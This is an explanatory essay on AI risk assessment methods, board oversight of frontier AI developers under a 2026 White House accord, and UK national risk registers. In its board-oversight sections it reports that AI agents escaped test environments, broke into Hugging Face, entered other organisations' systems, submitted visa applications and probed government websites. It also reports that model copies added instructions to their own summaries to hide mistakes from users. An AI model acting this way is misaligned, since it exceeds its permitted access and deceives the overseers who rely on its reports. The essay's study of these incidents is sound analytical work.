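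The research centre GovAI studied a single danger in more depth. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* is about programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. The main obstacle for attackers is finding a flaw in widely used software that lets a worm spread without anyone clicking on anything. GovAI asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters what would happen if AI made the ability to exploit such flaws widely available. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

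With so few respondents, the exact multiples mean little, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would reduce the risk most. The obstacle is the more useful result, because a company can test whether its model helps a moderately skilled attacker overcome it.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Using their workbook, an assessor examines an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could harm. For each one, the assessor writes scenarios, working forward from the system or backward from the harm. She then picks one of six levels of severity and a broad band of likelihood, because nobody knows enough to give an exact probability.

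The workbook was released as an early test version, so its value in practice is still unproven. When assessors disagree, the procedure favours the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid underestimating the risk. This is sensible for a single estimate, but it could distort the result when assessors multiply several. If the estimates for four links are each twice too high, their product is 16 times too high.

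Much of this work is still at the research stage. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed risk analysis and the assessment of loss-of-control risk as research priorities.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A company can set a limit in terms of risk, such as one successful grid attack in 20 years, or in terms of what a model can do or the computing power used to train it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observed that AI companies defined their limits by capability and did not seem to use risk thresholds.

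Capabilities are easier to test, but capability thresholds can be vaguely worded. SaferAI's article cites an OpenAI threshold that a model crosses if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Honest evaluators could disagree about what is meaningful, and a company in a hurry to release a model could choose the more convenient reading. Such a threshold also does not show how much a safeguard reduces the harm, because nobody has estimated the harm.

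A risk threshold can be less strict than it looks, because the result depends on which estimate is compared with it. In the grid example, the estimates ranged from 0.06 to 0.60 successful attacks a year. If the limit were 0.1, a company that wanted to release the model could pass by defending the lowest estimate.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also discusses an indirect use of risk thresholds, which avoids part of this problem. A company or government first decides how much risk it will tolerate, then works out which capability would probably push the risk above that level, and tests for that capability. The risk estimate is still uncertain, but people can debate it before any company has a finished model to sell.

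*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks for this kind of work. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities and the links between them, in which new evidence about one quantity changes the estimates of those that depend on it. If the AI model in the grid example did badly in a hacking test, the estimated success rate would fall, which would lower the expected loss. SaferAI built its nine models as Bayesian networks. The 2026 paper leaves open whether one large network or several small ones would work better, and says that researchers have hardly explored using such networks in AI risk management.

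### The case against extinction probabilities

Analysts estimating the risk of a cyberattack on a grid can draw on earlier cyberattacks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction have no comparable precedent to draw on. They accept that researchers may make such forecasts, but think governments should not base policy on them.

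Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes its citizens an explanation when it restricts their freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, and that a probability estimate alone doesn't justify the restriction. A forecaster could support her estimate with past cases, a reliable theory or her own record of good judgement, but they argue that none of these is available for extinction from AI.

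Forecasters have tried to estimate the risk from advanced AI by looking at animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that every event is unique to some degree, but think advanced AI is far too different from past cases to base a numerical estimate on them.

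Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relationship between size and frequency. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and political decisions, for which there is no comparable law.

The analysis then has to rely on personal judgement, which varies greatly from person to person. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a high estimate of the risk by the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one by the superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

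The most original part of the argument is that a good record of forecasting elections is no evidence of skill with tiny probabilities. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1 percent, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If both forecast events of every likelihood, from nearly impossible to nearly certain, reliably showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

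This result depends on the mix of questions. If the second forecaster were asked only about 1,000 unrelated one-in-a-million events and gave each a 1 percent chance, she would expect about ten to happen, but almost certainly none would. A test made up of rare events would therefore quickly show that her probabilities are too high. It still wouldn't show whether skill at forecasting dam failures carries over to AI, so the argument about track records depends on the earlier argument about the lack of similar cases.

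Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also penalize forecasters far more for calling an event impossible when it happens than for overstating the probability of a rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine why the estimates might be too low, because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

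Finally, they fear how officials would use the numbers. Even a 1 percent chance of losing billions of lives is such a large expected loss that it could justify almost any measure, including a halt to AI development. They want governments to reject such restrictions and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

The premises about past cases and theory hold up well for extinction, but much less well for cyberattacks, on which analysts have at least some data. Even for extinction, they show only that nobody can justify a precise number, which is no reason to think the risk is small. One reader made this point in a comment on the essay, asking how its authors can be so uncertain about the risk yet confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase it. Policies that help when the risk is negligible should also help when it is high.

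### Deciding without agreed probabilities

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they make forecasters accountable. Anyone can check later who was right about AI progress, which is much harder with a vague warning. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for nearer events, such as AI's results on a test or its effects on the economy. The remaining dispute is over whether someone who forecasts those well should be trusted on extinction. An analyst can partly avoid this question by dividing a scenario into links, some of which can be checked within a year or two. In the grid example, officials would soon learn whether groups were attempting more attacks.

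Others reply that analysts should publish ranges. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI using a chain of conditional probabilities, each of which could be wrong by orders of magnitude. His best estimate was about 1.6 percent, but he preferred to show the whole distribution, in which the risk was more likely than not to be below 3 percent. He argued that averages are misleading when the inputs are this uncertain.

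For a decision, though, the average loss can matter more than the typical one. If the three rows of the grid example were equally likely, the average loss would be $540 million, well above the $300 million in the middle row. A government that wanted to minimise its long-run losses should then use the higher figure. A range shows more of the uncertainty than a single number does, but it is based on the same guesses.

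A doctoral researcher who commented on Marcus's blog suggested that people care about the probability of doom because it affects what they would give up to reduce it. The researcher therefore proposed first finding the probability at which their choice would change. For the grid safeguard, that threshold was a success rate of 0.033. Two experts who put the rate at 0.05 and 0.20 disagree widely about the risk, but both should buy the safeguard because their estimates are above the threshold.

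When experts fall on both sides of the tipping point, an official can compare regrets, meaning how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice she could have made had she known the truth. If she buys the safeguard and the success rate turns out to be 0.02, her regret is $40 million. If she doesn't buy it and the rate turns out to be 0.20, her regret is $500 million. Buying it lets her keep her worst possible regret small without having to say how likely each case is. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a more elaborate version, robust decision making, in which a computer tests each policy against thousands of possible futures to find the conditions under which it fails.

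Governments can also decide in stages. Thames Estuary 2100, the British plan for protecting London from floods, sets out a sequence of measures that doesn't rely on a single forecast of sea level. Officials monitor the water and take the larger steps, such as replacing the Thames Barrier, sooner if it rises faster. A similar plan for AI might require tighter security once models passed a certain test, and a halt to training if agents escaped from a locked environment again. Such a plan requires warning signs that come early enough to act on. Sea level rises over decades, but Chan and colleagues fear that years of AI progress could take place within months.

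These methods work best for cheap measures. If the grid safeguard cost $400 million a year, the regret from buying it would be $340 million at the lowest success rate, and the regret from not buying it would be $200 million at the highest, so the official should not buy it. But if the highest plausible rate were 0.40 instead of 0.20, the regret from not buying would be $800 million, and she should buy it. Her choice would again depend on how bad the worst case could be, which is what the experts disagree about. A long halt to AI development would cost far more than any such safeguard, so a government considering a halt would still have to judge the probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

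## Risk oversight by company boards

An AI company's managers, rather than governments, usually decide whether to train or release a particular model, and the company's board of directors oversees those managers. A board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, approves major plans and checks how managers handle serious risks. Most directors of a large company do not work there, and they get most of their information about it from the managers they oversee. The board typically meets about eight times a year and leaves detailed questions to small committees, such as an audit committee.

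### What Delaware law asks of directors

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors must do. These courts give directors wide freedom in their decisions, even bad ones, but expect them to find out what is happening in the company. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in a case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure important information reaches them. Under a later ruling, directors breach this duty if they never try to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it.

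Judges threw out most of the lawsuits that relied on the Caremark duty, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule that managers had to pass such reports on. Blue Bell answered that it followed food safety regulations and that managers told the board about operations in general. The court did not think this was enough for a "mission critical" risk.

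The safety of AI models is probably as central to OpenAI or Anthropic as food safety was to Blue Bell, though no Delaware court appears to have ruled on the question. Model safety is much less central to a supermarket that uses AI to predict milk sales.

Directors can fulfil the Caremark duty and still take enormous risks. If they heard that a model had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, discussed it and approved the release anyway, they would probably be safe from a Caremark lawsuit as long as they didn't knowingly break the law. Delaware judges have mostly applied the duty to breaches of law. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in a SolarWinds software update that went to thousands of customers. Shareholders sued, alleging that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years, but a judge dismissed the case, partly because SolarWinds had not broken any law. Few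 laws yet specify how safe an AI model has to be.

A board's duty to oversee risk protects the company rather than the public. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so the company receives any damages. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle such a suit, and none of it went to the victims' families.

### Companies that use AI and companies that build it

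Company filings show that boards are paying more attention to AI. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72 percent of companies in the S&P 500 share index described AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023. Fewer companies disclose that their boards oversee it. ISS-Corporate, which advises companies on governance, found that nearly a third of S&P 500 companies disclosed some board oversight of AI in 2024. The accounting firm EY read the 2025 filings of 80 of the 100 largest American companies. Of those 80, 48 percent included AI among the risks their board oversees, up from 16 percent a year earlier, and 40 percent had assigned it to at least one board committee, up from 11 percent.

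These figures are more reliable than consultancies' surveys of directors, because anyone can check a filing. But they reflect only what companies disclose, and a board may supervise AI closely without mentioning it, or add a sentence about AI to its filing and change nothing else. In 2025 an advisory committee recommended that the US Securities and Exchange Commission require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

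Almost all of these companies use AI that others build. A bank that screens loan applications with AI risks discrimination and leaked data, but it can go back to its old method if the model performs badly. The directors of a company that builds advanced AI have to oversee decisions about whether to train a model that might help people make weapons or might escape its test environment. Only a handful of companies face that decision, so percentages are of little use for understanding how they handle it, and each board has to be examined individually.

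### The three lines model

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed that AI developers adopt the three lines model, which is common in banking. The first line is the researchers and product teams who build an AI model and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, security and law, who advise and challenge those teams. The third line is internal auditors, who assess how well the first two lines manage risk and report directly to the board.

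Suppose a team tests whether its new model can hack into computers and concludes that it can't. A risk specialist asks whether the tests were hard enough. An internal auditor later checks whether the team ran the tests it described, and whether a manager overruled the specialist to meet a deadline. If she finds a problem, she can tell the board without the chief executive's permission.

Schuett argued that dividing the work this way would expose risks nobody was handling and give the board a better view of management. In a second paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, he wrote that leading developers did not seem to follow best practice in risk governance. Internal auditors could find safety measures that had not been put into practice and take concerns from employees. He conceded that internal audit might not be enough, but thought developers should not skip such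 an obvious first step.

Banks also had internal auditors and risk departments before the 2008 financial crisis. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the three lines of defence had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". However, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli reported in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) that American banks whose risk managers had more power and independence before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and were less exposed to extreme losses. Cautious banks may also be more likely to appoint powerful risk managers, so this doesn't prove that the managers reduced the risk. It does suggest that formal structure matters less than whether others in the bank have to listen to the risk department.

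Internal audit may be harder to do well at an AI company than at a bank. A bank's auditor can compare a loan file with written rules, but there is no agreed way to show that an AI model is safe. Few people could judge a developer's tests, and most of those people could earn more by building models.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had shared a draft with the others before the meeting. The idea came from his conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Trump published the accord on his social network, Truth Social. It is one page long without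 the signatures, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it.

Each company promises four layers of controls. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". It will "empower an internal team" to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board will receive reports from those responsible for the other three layers and make sure the company deals with the findings.

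*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's wording on hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had reported tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The first joint timetable came two months later, on 3 December, when the companies' representatives met the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates given in the White House's statement.

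| Layer of the Accord | Closest part of the three lines model | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | First line | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Second line, with some of the third line's work | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | None; outside check | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
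| Independent board committee | The board, to which the third line reports | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The board committees are supposed to review their companies' compliance by the day the minimum standards for internal controls are due. An auditor hired at the end of December would have a month to examine a frontier developer before the review. The first reviews will therefore probably show whether each company has set up the four layers, but reveal very little about how well they work.

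The second layer also requires the internal team both to judge whether the controls work and to see that problems get fixed, two jobs that Schuett's model keeps apart. If the team helps fix the problems, it will later be checking its own work. The Accord's fourth layer includes "internal and external auditors" but doesn't require the internal auditors to be independent of management.

The Accord sets no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Trump described it as "morally binding" and self-regulating. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies may choose their own auditors and that the document contains no common testing method. The companies have agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to Folha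 de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), which was published after the December meeting.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends this flexibility. The think tank, which generally opposes regulation, argues that rules written in advance can hold back innovation and that licensing auditors would create other problems. It also notes that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for breaking a public promise. That threat is credible for promises anyone can check, such as hiring an outside auditor, but proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder.

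Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, compared the new processes to large companies' financial controls, according to Prokerala's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). The Accord uses the roles of financial auditing, but without its detailed accounting standards or the rules Congress added after the system failed. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and the next year Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then created a body to inspect auditors, restricted what else they could sell to the companies they audit, and exposed executives to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts.

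### Whether directors receive accurate reports

The case for a board committee on AI risk rests on four assumptions: its members receive accurate reports, understand them, are independent of the company's managers and can stop a release. If any of these is false, the committee may not make the company safer.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed him, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reported that Altman had told directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

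The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's firing for the new board. It found that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't weigh this finding against Toner's account.

In 2026, two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries New York Times reporting. They sent the emails months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

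The dates on which OpenAI's directors learned of these warnings and of the break-in don't appear to be public, nor do the dates on which the boards of Anthropic, Meta and Google learned of their own companies' incidents. Altman sits on OpenAI's board, but employees told the Times that he was not closely involved in security. At Blue Bell, too, managers had the reports, and the directors were vulnerable in court because nobody was required to pass such reports on to them.

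In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour by its models, about five to sixteen weeks after discovering them. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August. Directors may have known much earlier than the public, since companies often tell their boards things they don't publish. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), OpenAI has now promised to publish such reports faster, even before it has fully fixed a problem, and is introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues. OpenAI published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, five weeks after revealing the agents' escape.

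A newer problem appears in one of the six cases, where several copies of a model in training added instructions to their own summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user. If a company relied on such a model to summarise its test results, the report could already be wrong when it reached managers.

Some loss of information is normal in any large organisation. If a warning has to pass through four managers, and each passes on 80 percent of the warnings they receive, about 41 percent of warnings would reach the board. If an internal auditor with direct access to the board independently found 80 percent of the same problems, the board would hear about roughly 88 percent of them. This is the best argument for Schuett's proposal, but it depends on employees being willing to talk to the auditor. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight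 Collide* that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information. The company may have had good reason, but the dismissals could still make the researchers' colleagues more reluctant to report problems.

### Whether directors understand the reports

A director of an AI company has to judge evidence that AI researchers themselves dispute. Most company directors have backgrounds in business, finance or law. They can learn the steps of a risk analysis, but they may not notice that a test was too easy or that a model behaved better because it recognised the test.

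OpenAI has appointed researchers to its board's Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair in 2024, and Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and said that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

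He gave two reasons for thinking the danger was close. AI systems might soon be able to do all the research needed to improve AI. Companies also train their agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. He thought the incidents of 2026 showed that this was more than theoretical.

Christiano put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. These figures imply a yearly risk of about 6 percent in the second and third years. He described the numbers as a statement of his beliefs, not the output of a model that could produce precise estimates. Even a director with his knowledge therefore can't give the board a measured probability. Another expert on the same committee might say 0.1 percent, so the members have good reason to agree on a risk threshold beforehand.

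Experts also tend to have ties to the industry, because few people understand frontier models without having worked at a company that builds them. Christiano, for example, used to work at OpenAI.

### Whether directors are independent

A director usually counts as independent if they are not an employee of the company and have no other important financial tie to it. By that standard, OpenAI's committee has become more independent. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included Altman, whose decisions it was meant to examine. He left the committee that September, and it became a group of outside directors.

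The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the commercial company. After a reorganisation in October 2025, almost all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, though Kolter did not. This overlap complicated oversight, because directors on both boards had to want the company to succeed and also be ready to hold it back. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when making decisions about safety.

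A board's formal independence means less when one or two people control the shareholder votes. Zuckerberg said that boards would independently review the auditors' reports under the Accord, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). But he chairs Meta's board and holds about 60 percent of the company's shareholder votes, so he can replace any director who opposes him. Google's two founders together hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. An independent committee at either company can advise and object, but it can't expect to win a serious conflict with the controlling shareholders.

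At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company can appoint a majority of its directors, so investors who want faster growth can't simply vote in a friendlier board. This arrangement hasn't been through a public conflict like OpenAI's, so it is hard to know how well it would work in one.

### Whether directors can stop a release

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, which they had undisputed legal authority to do, but agreed to take him back five days later. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, had offered jobs to him and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had removed Altman then left the board. The board had given the staff almost no explanation for the dismissal, which made it easier to side with him.

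If WilmerHale was right about the board's motives, the episode did not test whether directors can stop a dangerous model. But a board that tried to stop one would face similar pressure. Employees who own shares would lose money and investors would object, while the evidence of danger might be too technical or too secret to explain in public. A board would probably have a better chance if it had published its release conditions in advance, because staff and investors would have known the rules when they joined or invested.

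The Safety and Security Committee has more specific powers than those the old board used. It can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model. The Accord's fourth layer requires committees to ensure that companies fix the problems they find, but it doesn't mention stopping anything.

Even binding authority over releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents were still being tested. Models that a company never sells can also do damage. To prevent such incidents, a committee needs a say in how the company trains and tests its models, and it needs to hear about tests before they begin. Directors who meet eight times a year can't approve every test, but they could set conditions that managers have to meet, such as working isolation from the internet, and have an internal auditor check compliance without warning.

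OpenAI's committee has generally worked with little public attention, but it came under more scrutiny after the company's agents probed government websites, according to BOL News' *Open AI faces new scrutiny as rogue AI agents probe government websites*. The public therefore can't easily tell whether the committee has ever changed a decision. Christiano wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. To meet that standard, the committee would have to publish some of its decisions, including times it told managers to wait.

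The Accord has not ended the incidents either. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that, two weeks after the signing, a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications, which prompted the federal task force's first action. The companies had not set dates for the controls by then, so the incident is little evidence of whether the controls will work.

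### What one board can do about its rivals

A board governs only its own company. Suppose five developers each have an independent 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 14 percent. If one board halted all of its company's dangerous work, the chance would fall to about 11.5 percent. It would fall less if customers and researchers moved to a rival that then sped up its work, and more if the company that stopped had been the most reckless of the five.

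Shareholders would bear only part of the damage from such a catastrophe. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose at most $1 trillion, so directors who thought only about them would ignore nine-tenths of the harm. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit against other people's interests and a stated public purpose. Their directors may give weight to the other $9 trillion of damage, but the companies still need investors' money to stay at the frontier.

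Christiano thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries, but that a single developer can do a lot to improve matters by strengthening its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about the risk. In September, Altman criticised companies that say they will be responsible only if others are. Internal audit and better-isolated tests cost little compared with training a frontier model, so competition is a poor excuse for not having them, though it is a much better reason for a board to hesitate before stopping development for a year.

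The Accord could make restraint easier by applying the same promises to several rivals, but its reach is limited. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer signed either. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

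Directors who want their company to slow AI development together with its competitors face a legal problem, because competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. Companies can probably share methods for testing models with little legal risk, but agreeing to delay the models themselves is far riskier unless a government requires or permits it.

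## AI in national risk assessment

A board is responsible for one company, but an accident at that company could cut off power or water for people who have never used its products. Governments prepare for emergencies regardless of who causes them, and many start by ranking the ones they might face. Britain has published such a ranking since 2008, and its method shows how ranking helps a government and why it works poorly for AI.

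### How Britain ranks emergencies

The full risk ranking, the National Security Risk Assessment, is secret. The public version, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and is mainly for emergency planners in businesses, charities and public services. It covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios.

Officials first choose a "reasonable worst case" scenario for each risk, rather than the most likely one. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of an event once officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, for example, they assume that half the population falls ill.

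Officials then place the scenario in one of five bands of likelihood: below 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 25 percent, and above 25 percent. Likelihood means the chance of the scenario happening within five years for accidents and natural hazards, and within two years for malicious acts such as terrorism, because those threats change faster. Officials also score the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on seven kinds of harm. The two scores determine the risk's cell in a five-by-five matrix. The unknown pandemic has a 5 to 25 percent likelihood and a catastrophic impact, which puts it in the same cell as a failure of the water supply.

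Each risk has a lead department, the one that handles the subject day to day. That department scores the risk and makes sure there are plans for it. Independently chaired panels of technical and scientific experts then review the scores, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

### Where AI appears in the 2026 register

In the new edition of the UK's National Risk Register, AI matters mostly because it makes other risks worse. The government added seven risks, including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water companies and police systems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* cites the rapid spread of AI as part of the background. The guide explains that AI can automate cyberattacks, make them faster and put them within reach of less skilled attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates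 UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the attacks on data infrastructure and water companies each have a 5 to 25 percent likelihood and a "moderate" impact, which means up to 200 deaths.

Neither the guide nor the press release mentions loss of control over AI among the new risks. The government published the register a week before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test.

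The UK government classes AI as a whole as a chronic risk. Chronic risks gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life, while acute risks are sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 describes 26 chronic risks, from climate change to skills shortages. The analysts thought probability scores work less well for slow problems that affect many systems at once, so they instead reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another.

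The four pages on AI focus on frontier systems. They cover biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, job losses and a possible arms race between countries. A diagram also includes the risk that frontier AI helps someone design biological weapons. The pages give no probabilities and do not mention loss of control.

Officials do consider loss of control elsewhere. In a written answer published by Parallel Parliament in February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to including such scenarios in the next register, but said that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology already included them. That register doesn't appear to be public, so a hospital or power company can't use it to plan.

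The distinction between acute and chronic risks suits climate change better than AI, because AI risks can develop slowly or suddenly. A country may come to depend on AI over ten years, but agents can escape from a test environment in an afternoon. Departments must show how chronic risks, including AI, affect the sudden emergencies they are responsible for, so the matrix accounts for AI where it worsens a danger that already has an entry, such as a cyberattack. The matrix still leaves out any emergency that no department has put forward.

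The government also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, and it could argue that this makes a separate entry unnecessary. A hospital needs a generator whether a storm or an AI system has cut off its power. But emergency planners also have to deal with the cause. After a storm, engineers can repair the lines without anyone undoing their work, whereas AI agents still active in the network might break in again. Ministers would also need to know who can order a data centre to disconnect.

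In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to better prepare the country for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that the announcement contained no timetable and imposed no obligations on developers.

### When experts disagree a hundredfold

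Suppose the government did add a loss-of-control scenario to the matrix. In this invented example, AI agents take over large numbers of computers and disrupt essential services for weeks, and several thousand people die. Half the experts consulted put the chance of this happening within five years at 0.1 percent, because they expect companies to notice escaped agents and shut them down. The other half say 10 percent, because they expect the agents to copy themselves faster than anyone can delete them. Both groups call the impact catastrophic, but the official filling in the matrix has to enter a single likelihood.

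| How the official arrives at the likelihood | Result | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first group's estimate | 0.1% | Below 0.2% |
| Accepts the second group's estimate | 10% | 5–25% |
| Takes the ordinary average | 5.05% | 5–25% |
| Takes the geometric average | 1% | On the line between 0.2–1% and 1–5% |
| Accepts the second group's estimate, but treats the event as malicious and counts two years | About 4.1% | 1–5% |

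The ordinary average only just puts the scenario in the same cell as an unknown pandemic. If the second group had said 9.8 percent, the average would have been 4.95 percent and the scenario would have been one band lower. The geometric average, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, gives a figure that neither group believes. The last row assumes the risk is the same every year, and shows that the official also has to decide whether an AI agent that breaks into computers counts as malicious. Neither answer is obviously right, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a better test score.

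Whichever row the official chooses, a reader of the finished matrix can't tell that the experts disagreed, which could lead to a bad decision. If a plan to isolate the affected networks would cost £20 million over the five years and prevent £5 billion of damage in the disaster, it would be worth the money at any likelihood above 0.4 percent. By the first group's estimate, the plan would cost more than it saves, while by the second group's it would save 25 times its cost. A minister who knew about the disagreement could ask for evidence to help decide between the estimates, such as an exercise in which engineers hunt for self-copying agents on a closed network.

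Showing a range instead of a single point would help a little. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government puts the likelihood of a large digital outage at from 1 percent to over 25 percent and its impact at from moderate to catastrophic, but the guide's summary matrix shows the risk in only one cell. Readers still could not tell from a range whether all the experts were unsure or two confident groups disagreed.

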